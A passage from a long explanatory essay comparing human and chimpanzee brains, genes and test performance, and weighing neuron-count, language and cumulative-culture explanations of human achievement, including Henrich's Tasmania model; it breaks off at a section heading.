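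Engineers building electronic machines can also skip some steps, such as the origin of life or of the eukaryotic cell, so it matters little to them if one of those was the lucky step. If the luck was in the design of nervous systems, they may face the same difficulty, although, unlike evolution, they have brains to study. Shulman and Bostrom note that even an easy evolutionary path would not guarantee that engineers could repeat it. They estimate that simulating all the nervous systems in our evolutionary past within one year would take at least 10<sup>31</sup> operations per second, while the fastest computer of the time could perform 10<sup>16</sup>. Engineers have since learned much more about the difficulty by training artificial neural networks, where they can count their failures as well as their successes.

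## How humans and chimpanzees differ in brains, genes and test results

If a single lucky step separates humans from chimpanzees, it happened within the last few million years and may have left measurable traces. Biologists have compared the two species' brains, genes and scores on the same tests.

### Brains

A human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, in a body that is only somewhat heavier. To find out how many neurons this adds, the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues dissolve brain tissue until only the cell nuclei are left floating in a liquid. They then stain the nuclei that belong to neurons and count them in small samples. Humans have about 86 billion neurons, against an estimated 28 billion in chimpanzees and 33 billion in gorillas, according to *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?*

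The cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer involved in planning and language, holds only about 16 billion of the neurons in a human brain. In 2016 Christine Collins and colleagues estimated that half of a chimpanzee's cortex held 3.7 billion neurons, which implies about 7.4 billion for the whole. By those figures, humans have a little over twice as many cortical neurons as chimpanzees, though the chimpanzee figure comes from a single animal.

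The location of the neurons matters. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports 257 billion neurons in an African elephant, three times the human total. But 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement, and only 5.6 billion were in the cortex.

The human brain has a remarkable number of neurons, about 86 billion, but is otherwise much like what a biologist would expect of a primate. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* reports that it has the mass expected of a primate brain with that many neurons, and the expected ratio of neurons in the cortex to neurons elsewhere. Primate neurons stay about the same size as brains get larger, so the number of neurons grows roughly in step with the brain's mass. In rodents, neurons get larger as brains do, so a rodent with 86 billion neurons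 would need a brain of about 35 kilograms.

Researchers disagree about whether the prefrontal cortex is an exception. This area behind the forehead helps people plan and resist distractions. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* repeats early twentieth-century figures from the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann, who put it at nearly 30% of the cortex in humans and 17% in chimpanzees. In 2018, Chad Donahue and colleagues used brain scans and found a much smaller difference, with a prefrontal share about 1.2 times as large in humans. The estimates differ partly because anatomists don't agree on where the prefrontal cortex ends.

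Human and chimpanzee brains are also wired differently. The arcuate fasciculus is a bundle of fibres that connects regions at the front of the brain with regions in the temporal lobe, at the side. In humans, these regions are important for language. In 2008 James Rilling and colleagues traced the bundle in both species with scans that track the movement of water along nerve fibres. It reached far into the temporal lobe in humans, but this part of the connection was much weaker in chimpanzees. Such scans show the fibres' routes only indirectly and can miss some of them, but the difference was large.

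Human brains also take longer to mature. Nerve fibres acquire a fatty coating, myelin, that speeds up their signals. Daniel Miller and colleagues found in 2012 that myelin in the chimpanzee cortex reaches about its full level by sexual maturity, whereas people keep adding it into their twenties. This gives experience more time to shape the brain's connections, and people spend much of that time being taught.

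### Genes

The familiar claim that humans and chimpanzees share about 99% of their DNA is based only on single-letter differences. An international consortium that published a draft of the chimpanzee genome in 2005 found about 35 million of these in the stretches that matched, or 1.2% of the letters compared. It also found about five million places where one species had letters that the other lacked. Some of these insertions and deletions are long, so they add roughly another 3%. Counting both kinds of difference gives about the 95% that the sceptic quotes in Yudkowsky's dialogue.

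The draft was incomplete where DNA repeats itself, because the machines of the time read short pieces and nobody could tell which copy of a repeat a piece came from. Yoo, Rhie and colleagues (2025), in *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, used machines that read much longer pieces and assembled nearly complete genomes of chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas, two species of orangutan and the siamang, a gibbon. Between 12.5% and 27.3% of an ape genome failed to align with another or had no simple one-to-one match. That range covers comparisons among several apes, most of them less closely related than humans and chimpanzees, so it isn't an estimate for humans and chimpanzees alone.

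Yoo and colleagues found counterparts in each ape for at least 99% of human genes, so these percentages don't mean that an eighth of our genes are new. They also predict that slightly more than a thousand genes have been gained, duplicated or lost in comparison with humans. Much of the unmatched DNA consists of repeats that multiply and shrink quickly near the middles and ends of chromosomes, and some of the mismatch comes from limits of the matching software. Comparing one person with one ape can also mistake a variant that only some people carry for a difference between species. *Intraspecific sequence variation and complete genomes* describes an alignment of eight human and twelve ape sequences that helps distinguish the two.

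A few of the genes found only in humans affect how the brain grows. One of them, ARHGAP11B, arose around five million years ago as a partial copy of an older gene. In 2015 Marta Florio and colleagues added it to mouse embryos, which then made more of the stem cells that produce neurons for the cortex. In some of the embryos the cortex, normally smooth in mice, began to fold. The next year they traced the effect to one DNA letter, changed from C to G. The change makes the cell cut 55 extra letters out of the gene's message, so the protein ends in a different chain of 47 amino acids. In 2020 Michael Heide and colleagues gave the gene to marmosets, small monkeys whose cortex is nearly smooth, and the fetuses grew a larger and more folded cortex. The researchers ended the experiment before birth, so nobody knows whether the monkeys would have been more intelligent.

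NOTCH2NL, a small family of genes, began as incomplete copies of the gene NOTCH2. Chimpanzees and gorillas have copies too, but theirs don't work. A copy became functional in human ancestors, probably three to four million years ago. Two teams reported in 2018 that these genes keep stem cells dividing for longer before they turn into neurons, so the brain ends up with more neurons. People who lack the stretch of chromosome that contains some of these genes often have unusually small heads, and people with an extra copy often have large ones, though other genes in the stretch may contribute.

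Other changes affect when genes are switched on. In 1975 Mary-Claire King and Allan Wilson suspected that such changes mattered most, because the proteins of the two species seemed too similar to explain the differences in their bodies and behaviour. In 2015 Lomax Boyd and colleagues compared mouse embryos carrying the human or the chimpanzee version of one genetic switch. The two versions differ by 16 DNA letters, and the embryos with the human version had brains about 12% larger.

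### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

In most comparisons of human and ape abilities, researchers tested different animals on different tasks. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) used the same sixteen tasks to compare 106 chimpanzees in African sanctuaries, 32 orangutans in Indonesia and 105 German children aged two and a half. The chimpanzees averaged ten years old and the orangutans six. Each participant was new to the tasks and took three to five hours over several days to complete them.

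Herrmann and colleagues wanted to compare two explanations of human intelligence. If humans simply have more general intelligence, the children should beat the apes by about the same margin on everything. If humans instead evolved special skills for learning from one another, young children should be ahead on social tasks and about level on physical ones. These were the average scores, as percentages of correct responses:

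| Task | What it required | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Space** | | | | |
| Spatial memory | Remembering where rewards are | 91 | 95 | 85 |
| Object permanence | Tracking a reward moved out of sight | 79 | 64 | 60 |
| Rotation | Tracking it as the hiding places rotate | 55 | 56 | 46 |
| Transposition | Tracking it as they swap places | 57 | 70 | 47 |
| **Quantities** | | | | |
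| Relative numbers | Choosing the larger amount | 71 | 66 | 64 |
| Addition | Choosing after more is added | 64 | 69 | 61 |
| **Causality** | | | | |
| Noise | Finding a reward from its sound | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| Shape | Finding it from the bulge it makes | 83 | 68 | 64 |
| Tool use | Raking in a reward with a stick | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| Tool properties | Choosing a tool that works | 71 | 61 | 63 |
| **Social learning** | Copying a demonstrated solution | 86 | 10 | 7 |
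| **Communication** | | | | |
| Comprehension | Using a person's cues to a hiding place | 84 | 63 | 65 |
| Pointing | Showing a person where a reward is | 72 | 74 | 73 |
| Attentional state | Adapting gestures to where a person is looking | 59 | 34 | 26 |
| **Theory of mind** | | | | |
| Gaze following | Looking where a person looks | 45 | 22 | 17 |
| Intentions | Seeing what a person tried but failed to do | 85 | 59 | 56 |

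Children and chimpanzees both averaged 68% on the physical tasks, while on the social tasks the children averaged 74% and the chimpanzees 36%. Herrmann and colleagues took this as strong support for the second explanation.

The causality and social averages each depend heavily on one task. The causality average counts tool use as much as each of the other three tasks, although it consisted of a single trial with a stick. Without it, the children lead on causality by 80% to 63%. Social learning makes up a third of the social average, although it consisted of only three trials. Leaving it out shrinks the children's social lead from 38 points to 20, which makes the division between physical and social skills less sharp. Herrmann and colleagues note that humans might be special in grasping hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

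A person gave every test and demonstration, so only the children were dealing with their own species. The children also had a parent in the room. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies with the same social tasks found no sign that this mattered, and that the apes were bolder than the children around new people and objects. But familiarity with people might help an ape copy them even if shyness is no obstacle. Primatologist Frans de Waal, in *Are Humans Smarter Than Chimps?*, warns that such details often decide the result. His team noticed that its monkeys did badly at recognizing faces on the one day of the week when a fidgety student ran the tests.

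Other animals' scores also raise doubts about what the tasks measure. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, found that macaques and baboons did about as well as apes overall. *The lemur baseline* reports that lemurs did as well as monkeys and better than apes on the theory-of-mind tasks. It also suggests that some species failed the social-learning task because their hands were too clumsy. Another study, *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, extends the comparison to birds. These results may mean that apes are less exceptional than people thought, or that the tasks are too coarse to detect their advantages. If the tasks miss differences between lemurs and chimpanzees, they may also miss some between chimpanzees and toddlers.

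The children were also very young, because Herrmann and colleagues wanted to test them before school had much influence. *On the working memory of humans and great apes* (Read, Manrique and Walker, 2022) describes a later study in which Victoria Wobber and colleagues compared children with chimpanzees and bonobos of the same ages. At two, the children and apes did about equally well on physical tasks. By four, the children did better on those too, while the apes had hardly improved. So the tie on physical tasks applies to one stage of childhood. These results don't show how much of the children's later lead comes from the brain's own development and how much from what other people teach them.

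### A chimpanzee's memory for numbers

The best-known case of a chimpanzee beating humans involves Ayumu, a young male at Kyoto University. In *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (2007), Inoue and Matsuzawa reported teaching six chimpanzees, three mothers and their young, to touch the numerals 1 to 9 in order on a screen. In the main test, five numerals appeared briefly and then turned into white squares. The player had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals they hid. A player who guessed had a 1 in 120 chance of getting the order right.

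When the numerals stayed visible for 650 milliseconds, Ayumu and nine university students both got about 80% right. At 210 milliseconds, too short a time to look around the screen, Ayumu stayed near 80% but the students fell to about 40%, according to Science News Explores' *Primate memory showdown*. His mother, Ai, did worse than the average student. Inoue and Matsuzawa concluded that young chimpanzees are better at this kind of memory than adult humans, although Ayumu was the only young chimpanzee in the comparison.

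He had also practised much more than the students. When Silberberg and Kearns (2009) trained two people on the task, both people matched his accuracy (*Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*). In *Humans 1, Chimps 0*, the blogger Jason Collins corrects his 2012 post, which had the opposite title, and notes that the claim of chimpanzee superiority has spread widely.

It is less clear who would do better with more numerals. For *The Chimp Challenge*, Roberts and Quillinan put a version of the game online, which about 170 people played. With five numerals shown for 210 milliseconds or less, 66 players came within five percentage points of Ayumu's score, though this version was easier because it always used consecutive numerals starting from 1. With nine numerals, players succeeded in only 75 of 2,347 attempts. De Waal says that Ayumu remembers up to nine with 80% accuracy,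 but the 2007 timed test used only five, and Roberts and Quillinan cite a later report of 80% with eight. Nobody seems to have given people as much practice as Ayumu with eight or nine numerals. His scores at those lengths may therefore still be the best recorded, but his success with five doesn't show that chimpanzees have a kind of memory that people lack.

Results on working memory, the information someone can keep in mind and use at one time, conflict more directly. Read and colleagues put its capacity at one to three items in chimpanzees and five to nine in adult humans. One of their main pieces of evidence comes from Bossou in Guinea, where chimpanzees crack nuts by placing them on one stone and hitting them with another. About a quarter never learn to do it, despite seeing others do it every day. They hit the nut with a fist or pound it on the ground, as if they could handle only two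 of the three objects at once. In Taï National Park in Ivory Coast, where tree roots serve as fixed anvils, all the chimpanzees learn to crack nuts.

This fits a limit of two or three items, but animals can fail to learn for many reasons. In a test in which chimpanzees had to remember which boxes they had already searched, the best ones kept track of at least four boxes, and one young chimpanzee kept track of more than seven, according to The Conversation's *Chimpanzees' working memory is remarkably similar to our own*. In SEED Lab's *New study on chimpanzee working memory*, Christoph Völter, one of the researchers, compares their performance to that of seven-year-old children. The human figure is also uncertain. Read and colleagues cite work by the psychologist Nelson Cowan suggesting that people can focus on only about four items at once and reach seven by tricks such as grouping. Humans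 have either several times the working memory of chimpanzees or not much more, depending on which figures one compares.

### Calls, beliefs and pretending

Apes have shown several abilities that once seemed uniquely human. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* describes how chimpanzees look in advance towards the place where a person wrongly believes an object is hidden. Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest three more such abilities, two of them in bonobos.

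The first is combining calls so that the meaning of the whole depends on the meanings of the parts. Mélissa Berthet, Martin Surbeck and Simon Townsend recorded 700 calls and call combinations from wild bonobos and noted more than 300 details of the situation each time, such as what the caller was doing. They used these details to map the calls, placing those used in similar situations close together. They reported in 2025 that four combinations had meanings related to their parts. In three of these, one call seemed to modify the other, as "former" does in "former chemist", which describes someone who is no longer a chemist. In the same year, Cédric Girard-Buttoz and colleagues found that wild chimpanzees in Taï also combine pairs of calls in several ways that change their meaning.

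This narrows the gap between ape calls and the simplest phrases but does little to close the gap with full sentences, because people can put phrases inside other phrases without limit and talk about last year's harvest or a number nobody has written down. The researchers also had to infer meanings from the visible context, so they may have missed some or read in others.

The study of belief revision is stronger evidence because the researchers could control what the animals knew. Hanna Schleihauf and colleagues (2025) showed sanctuary chimpanzees boxes, one of which contained food. A chimpanzee might first hear something rattle in one box, which is weak evidence, and then see food through a window in another, which is strong evidence. It usually switched boxes when the new evidence was stronger and kept its first choice when the new evidence was weaker. The chimpanzees also gave a clue less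 weight when they learned something that undermined it, such as that a stone had made the rattling or that the food in the window was only a picture.

Weighing evidence is a basic part of science, and this result suggests that apes can do at least a simple version of it. But the chimpanzees judged where food was from clues they had just seen or heard. Scientists also have to weigh reports from people they have never met about things they can't see.

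The evidence for pretending comes from one animal, Kanzi, a bonobo who grew up among people and learned to communicate by pointing at symbols. In a study reported in 2026, Amalia Bastos and Christopher Krupenye pretended to pour juice into two empty cups, pretended to empty one of them, and asked Kanzi where the juice was. He pointed to the correct cup about two-thirds of the time, when guessing would have given half. When he could choose between real and pretend juice, he usually chose the real juice, so he probably didn't believe that the empty cup was full. Kanzi's success suggests that an ape's brain can keep track of an imaginary object. It doesn't show that wild bonobos ever do so, and his unusual upbringing may be why he could.

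These findings don't change what apes have achieved, but fewer abilities could now explain the difference because humans have them and apes completely lack them. The explanation could still be a difference of degree, or in how abilities work together.

### From stone tools to science

Yoo and colleagues date the split between the human and chimpanzee lines to between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago, somewhat later than the seven million years often inferred from fossils. Archaeologists have found stone tools older than the 2.4-million-year-old ones described in the essay on Edge, although they disagree about the very oldest. Taking six million years for the split, the main events look like this:

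| Years ago | Event | Share of the time since the split already past |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 million | Oldest reported stone tools (disputed) | 45% |
| 2.6 million | Sharp stone flakes | 57% |
| 1.8 million | Handaxes | 70% |
| 300,000 | Oldest known fossils of *Homo sapiens* | 95% |
| 12,000 | Farming | 99.8% |
| 5,200 | Writing | 99.91% |
| 400 | Telescopes and modern experimental science | 99.993% |

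The oldest *Homo sapiens* skulls, from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, are about 300,000 years old and held brains about as large as those of people today. If we measure achievement by machines or scientific knowledge, nearly all of the difference between humans and chimpanzees arose after the brain had reached its present size, in the last 5% of the time since the two lineages split. If we measure it by how each species makes its living, more of the difference arose earlier. People 300,000 years ago already used fire and hunted large animals with spears, and no chimpanzee population does either in the way humans do.

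A brain can change without growing. The Jebel Irhoud brains were longer and lower than ours, and Simon Neubauer and colleagues estimate that the rounder modern shape appeared gradually, between 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. Some late change in the brain may have helped make science possible.

But living people are evidence against the need for such a change. Some populations in southern Africa began to separate from others 200,000 or more years ago, and children from every population can learn physics if taught. The simplest explanation is that their shared ancestors could have learned it too. This isn't conclusive, since the populations never separated completely and a useful gene could have spread between them later. It is much harder to attribute farming, writing and science to a change in the brain. Farming and writing began independently in several parts of the world within a few thousand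 years, and other peoples learned them from their neighbours without needing new genes.

### In what sense the difference is small

The biological difference is small in some respects. Human and chimpanzee brains have the same general layout, most genes have counterparts in both species, and six million years is a short time in the history of life. But tripling the number of neurons in that time is a large change for an organ that uses so much energy.

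Nobody has a common scale for comparing these differences with achievement. A letter of DNA is a poor unit, because one letter in ARHGAP11B can change how many stem cells a fetus makes, while millions of letters in repeated DNA can differ with no known effect on the brain. Chimpanzees also vary much more genetically than people do, yet Herrmann and colleagues unexpectedly found no significant difference between the species in how much individuals' scores varied.

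Brain size is a better guide but not a reliable one. One common measure compares an animal's brain size with what is typical for its body size. Capuchin monkeys score higher than gorillas on this measure but don't do better on tests, as *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* points out. A chimpanzee's brain is more than twice as large as a baboon's, yet Schmitt and colleagues' baboons scored about as well as apes on most of the tasks. A test can rank species only on the abilities it covers, and *Mixed Signals and Interspecies Variation in the Plasticity of Adult Mammal Brains* cautions against calling any species uniformly more intelligent than another.

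It therefore makes no sense to say that a 1% change in biology produced a millionfold change in capability, because both figures depend on what is counted. The 1% would change if biologists included inserted DNA or compared numbers of neurons, and the millionfold figure would change if capability were measured by spears made rather than Nobel Prizes won.

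## Why a small biological change had such large effects

Chimpanzees in the Taï forest of Ivory Coast were cracking nuts with stones 4,300 years ago, and the stones archaeologists dug up there resemble the ones chimpanzees use today. In the same period, people went from early writing to spacecraft. There are three main explanations for how such similar animals came to differ so much. Humans may have more of what other primates have. They may have a new component, which most proponents of this explanation connect with language. Or each person may be only somewhat cleverer than an ape, but start from what earlier people learned.

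The explanations imply different things about individuals and about history:

| Main cause | A person who inherited no knowledge would be | Achievements would have grown |
|---|---|---|
| More neurons | Far ahead of any ape | As brains grew |
| A new component | Far ahead wherever the component helps | Soon after it appeared |
| Accumulated knowledge | Somewhat ahead of an ape | Slowly, then faster, with little change in the brain |

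Researchers can only test the middle column indirectly, because raising children without language or company would ruin their lives and invalidate the experiment.

### A bigger primate brain

Suzana Herculano-Houzel's neuron counts suggest that humans have an ordinary primate brain of unusual size. She thinks the number of neurons in the cortex is the main reason for human abilities, which would help explain how a few genes could have made such a difference. Early in development, the stem cells that will supply the cortex repeatedly divide in two. One extra round of doubling would take a chimpanzee's estimated 7.4 billion cortical neurons to 14.8 billion, close to the human 16 billion. Real development is more complicated, but a gene can add neurons by keeping stem cells dividing for longer, without specifying where each neuron goes.

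Some evidence also suggests that quantity matters. In 2007 Robert Deaner and colleagues combined the results of many tests on nonhuman primates and found that species with larger brains tended to do better. Total brain size predicted their performance better than brain size relative to body size did.

But there are exceptions. In 2014 Heidi Mortensen and colleagues estimated that a long-finned pilot whale has 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, more than twice the human number. Herculano-Houzel doubts that estimate, which comes from a different counting method. *Homo floresiensis*, a small human relative that lived on the Indonesian island of Flores until about 50,000 years ago, had a brain about as large as a chimpanzee's and apparently made stone tools. Among living people, brain size predicts intelligence poorly. Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues combined 88 studies in 2015 and found a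 correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and test scores, so volume accounts for about 6% of the variation in scores.

The timing is a bigger problem for the neuron-count explanation. Brains reached about their present size 300,000 years ago, but nobody farmed for most of the time since. Large brains may well have made farming and science possible, and people may then have needed a long time to work them out. If so, much of the explanation lies in what people did during that time.

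### A new component for language

In a 2002 paper in *Science*, Marc Hauser, Noam Chomsky and Tecumseh Fitch divided language into abilities that other animals share, such as hearing and memory, and abilities unique to humans and to language. They suggested that the unique part might be only recursion, the ability to put a structure inside another structure of the same kind. They also thought recursion might have evolved for something other than language, such as navigation or counting.

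Robert Berwick and Chomsky made a bolder proposal in their 2016 book *Why Only Us*. They reduce the new component to one operation, Merge, which combines two items into a unit. A speaker can merge "the" with "hunter", merge "saw" with the result, and continue until there is a sentence. That sentence can then go inside a larger one, such as "Anna said that she saw the hunter". If there are ten names to choose from, each added layer of the form "Anna said that" multiplies the number of possible sentences by ten, and there is no limit to the number of layers.

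Berwick and Chomsky think that a slight rewiring of the brain produced Merge, perhaps around 80,000 years ago, and that humans used it to think before they used it to communicate. They see no halfway stage, because an operation either can apply to its own results, and so has no fixed limit, or it can't. If they are right, a tiny biological change gave humans an unlimited range of thoughts all at once.

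Attempts to teach apes language support the idea that apes lack something humans have. In the 1970s Herbert Terrace and colleagues taught about 125 signs to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. Nim combined many of them, but his longer strings were mostly repetition, and the average length of his utterances hardly increased. Human children do far better with much less help. When Nicaragua opened schools for deaf children in the late 1970s, the pupils developed a new sign language that none of their teachers knew. The children supplied much of this language themselves, but it also improved as it was passed on, and the younger pupils who learned it from the first group used a more systematic grammar.

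Steven Pinker and Ray Jackendoff replied to Hauser, Chomsky and Fitch in 2005 that much else about language seems special to humans, including how people learn words and the sound patterns of speech. They thought language evolved gradually because it was useful for communication. A language with one level of embedding is better than one with none, even if the grammar that eventually evolves has no limit. People seldom use much of that unlimited range, since even three clauses nested in the middle of one another are very hard to follow.

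Bart de Boer and colleagues (2020) calculated that several mutations with moderate effects were a more probable route than a single mutation with a huge benefit. Such a mutation is much more likely to spread once it has occurred, but it is also much less likely to occur. The proposed date is also doubtful, because the southern African populations that began to separate from others before then have the same capacity for language. If the change is older, it did not lead quickly to new achievements.

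Humans therefore probably have something for language that apes lack or have only in rudimentary form. The evidence that it was a single thing and that it arrived suddenly is much weaker.

### Inheriting what others learned

In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills died beside Cooper Creek in central Australia, where the Yandruwandha people lived well. The Yandruwandha diet included cakes made from nardoo, a fern containing an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. Their way of preparing it removed most of the danger. The explorers also lived on nardoo, but they seem to have skipped part of the preparation, and they grew weaker although they ate plenty. A third man, John King, survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

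The explorers had large brains and a fully developed language, but they lacked knowledge that no one could work out in a few weeks while going hungry. Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich, who study how culture evolves, use cases like this to argue that humans live in so many places because they learn solutions from earlier generations, often without knowing why they work. The psychologist Michael Tomasello compares the process to a ratchet, which turns forwards but can't slip back. People copy a technique accurately enough to keep it until somebody improves it, then copy the improvement. This fits the finding by Herrmann and colleagues that the toddlers they tested were furthest ahead of apes at learning from a demonstration.

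When people already copy a skill accurately, a small gain in accuracy can make the skill last much longer. In the simplest case, each person teaches the skill to one pupil, who later teaches one more, and every pupil copies it correctly with probability p. The chance that the first failure comes at the k-th attempt is p<sup>k−1</sup>(1 − p), since k − 1 pupils must succeed before one fails. The expected number of attempts up to and including the first failure is then 1/(1 − p), which is 10 if p is 0.90, 20 if it is 0.95 and 100 if it is 0.99. Raising p from 0.90 to 0.95 therefore doubles the expected number of attempts, whereas raising it from 0.50 to 0.55 increases the number only from 2 to about 2.2.

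Complicated skills need even better copying. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, describes how foragers in Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps with seven different tools. If a pupil has a 95% chance of getting each step right, and any mistake spoils the arrow, the chance of getting all 14 right is 0.95<sup>14</sup>, or 49%, and the skill lasts about two attempts. At 99% per step it lasts nearly eight, and at 99.9% about 72. A modest improvement in copying can therefore determine whether a skill survives long enough for anyone to improve it.

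### Simulating the ratchet

In the chain of pupils, the life of a skill rises more and more steeply as copying becomes more accurate, but it never suddenly jumps. Lewis and Laland (2012), in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, looked for such a jump by simulating a whole population's stock of techniques. They varied how often the population lost a technique, rather than p itself, and treated a low rate of loss as the result of accurate copying, because earlier work had established that accurate copying makes techniques last longer.

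Each simulated population began with two of ten possible basic techniques. At every step, the population invented another of the basic techniques, combined two techniques, modified one, or lost one. Less useful techniques were more likely to disappear. Lewis and Laland ran 5,000 steps for each population and varied the probabilities of the four events.

If more than half of the events were losses, hardly anything accumulated, and at times some populations had no techniques at all. At exactly half, a little accumulated. When losses fell to 40%, the number, complexity and usefulness of the techniques all rose sharply. Loss explained 75% of the variation in a combined measure of cumulative culture, while the rate of combining techniques, on its own, explained 30%. The rate of inventing new basic techniques made no significant difference.

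The threshold near one half follows partly from arithmetic. Every event either adds a technique or removes one, so the number of techniques can keep growing only if additions outnumber losses. Once a population has all ten basic techniques, only combination and modification can add more. This explains two cases that Lewis and Laland plotted, both with losses at 40% of events. When combination and modification together made up 30% of events, the number of techniques levelled off at fewer than a hundred. When they made up 50%, it climbed into the hundreds and was still accelerating. Lewis and Laland also ran simulations in which the four rates varied independently, and the loss rate still mattered most.

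The simulations are evidence that slightly better copying can lead to a very different kind of culture if a species loses techniques about as fast as it improves them. We can't tell from them whether our ancestors were in that position, because, as Lewis and Laland note, nobody had measured how accurately different species copy.

One possible reason accurate copying is so rare, despite its value, is that the first good imitator in a species has nobody worth imitating. The ability becomes very useful only when there is a stock of techniques too difficult for one animal to invent, and that stock can't build up until many animals are good at copying. In simulations for *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, cumulative culture evolved under a wide range of conditions if social learning was already widespread and copying was more than 85% accurate. When the simulated animals began by learning mainly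 on their own, which is more plausible, the required accuracy was nearly 100%. The model was deliberately unfavourable to social learning, so these figures may be too high. *The evolution of high-fidelity social learning* (2020) likewise suggests that accurate copying evolves under stricter or less common conditions than social learning in general, which could be why many animals learn from one another but few build on what they learn.

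### How many people it takes

In Henrich's model, skills can improve even though nobody copies perfectly. For example, if a group of people all try to learn bone carving from the best carver, most end up worse than their teacher, but a few do better through luck or experiment, and the best of those becomes the next teacher.

Two numbers describe the copying. The first, α, is how far a typical pupil falls short of the teacher. The second, β, is how much pupils differ from one another. Henrich assumed that their results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that statisticians use for extreme values such as the highest flood in a year. With this curve, the best of N people is better than the average person by β ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. Learning from the best therefore raises the average by β ln N, while imperfect copying changes it by −α + βε, where ε is a constant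 of about 0.577. The total change in average skill per generation is

−α + β(ε + ln N).

If this is positive, the skill improves from one generation to the next, and if it is negative, the skill decays. It is positive only when the number of learners, N, exceeds a critical value of e<sup>α/β − ε</sup>. If α/β is 7, the critical value is about 616. If α/β falls to 6, because pupils have become slightly better at understanding what the teacher is doing, it drops to about 227. A population of 400 would lose the skill in the first case and keep improving it in the second.

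The number of people someone can learn from matters for the same reason. Suppose a hard skill has α = 8, an easier one has α = 6, and β is 1 for both. With 4,000 learners, the hard skill improves by 0.87 per generation and the easier one by 2.87. With 1,000 learners, the easier skill still improves, by 1.48, but the hard one gets worse by 0.52. Less obviously, the model also implies that variety helps, because pupils who all make the same mistake produce no lucky improvements.

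Apes may be at a disadvantage on both counts. Kim Hill and colleagues estimated in 2014 that a man in a foraging society could watch more than 300 other men making tools over his lifetime, while a male chimpanzee interacts with only about 20 other males. By Henrich's formula, a pool of 20 can sustain skills with α/β up to about 3.6, and a pool of 300 up to about 6.3. This calculation assumes that apes learn the same way people do, which they probably don't, so their real limit is likely lower.

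### Tasmania

Henrich developed the model to explain why Tasmanians had such simple tools. People walked to Tasmania from mainland Australia at least 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tools. The Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres away across the strait had almost all of those and hundreds more, including boomerangs, fishing nets and spear-throwers.

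The Tasmanians had once made bone tools. At one site, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone ones from 7,000 years ago, one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago, and none from after about 3,500 years ago. Fish bones also disappeared from sites across the island by 3,800 years ago, and Europeans reported that the Tasmanians were disgusted by the idea of eating fish. Meanwhile, their stone tools got somewhat better. This roughly fits the formula, which implies that when a population shrinks, easy skills keep improving while hard ones decay. Henrich estimated that there were only about 800 potential learners of a typical skill when Europeans arrived. He assumed that the Tasmanians were as intelligent as anyone else, in contrast to an earlier suggestion that isolation had slowly impaired their minds.

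Some archaeologists thought the Tasmanians had given up things they did not need in their climate. Henrich replied that the people of Tierra del Fuego lived in a colder but otherwise similar place, also hunted seals, and had nets, barbed spears, bows and sewn clothing. The Fuegians had remained in contact with larger populations to the north.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, argue that most of the supposed losses may never have happened. Bone points are the only tools the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and they are easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Afterwards the Tasmanians still wove baskets, built bark canoes and mined ochre, all of which are harder. They may never have fished, since the fish bones might have come from the stomachs of seals. Henrich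 had discussed that possibility and answered that their failure to start fishing would be just as puzzling. That may be so, but if they never fished, the absence of fishing can't be evidence that isolation made them lose skills.

Vaesen and colleagues also object that people in small societies learn mostly from their parents rather than from the best expert. In Henrich's equations, this slows change but leaves the critical population the same, unless people learn only from their parents. Vaesen had earlier concluded, in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* (2012), that Henrich's model largely withstood changes to its assumptions, although a later model based on it did not. A more basic problem is that the effect of population size depends on how complexity is defined. In *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (2014), Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes defined it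 by how much the parts of a technique depend on one another, instead of by how hard the technique is to copy, and found that population size mattered much less.

Comparisons of living and recent societies give mixed results. In *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (2013), Collard, Ruttle and colleagues found that among 40 farming and herding groups, the larger groups had more kinds of tools and more complex tools. But Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that compared population size with at least one other possible cause, such as the risk of food shortages, and only two found that population size mattered. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* mentions the further objection that some small populations have maintained very complex technology.

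Henrich, Boyd and colleagues reply in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that most of the negative studies used the wrong population size. The theory concerns how many people share knowledge, and that number may be large even for a small group if it often meets its neighbours. They are right about the theory, but this also makes it harder to test, since few researchers have measured how many people share knowledge. They left the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper.

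A better-documented loss occurred in north-western Greenland. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older, more knowledgeable Polar Inuit, and the survivors stopped making kayaks, bows and fishing spears. These tools were still needed, because the Polar Inuit took them up again after Inuit from Baffin Island arrived in the 1860s and showed them how. This supports the idea that useful knowledge can disappear when too few people have it, even if Tasmania turns out to be a poor example. It doesn't support the exact formula, which describes a slow decline in a small population rather than the sudden loss of experts.

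### Puzzle boxes and paper planes

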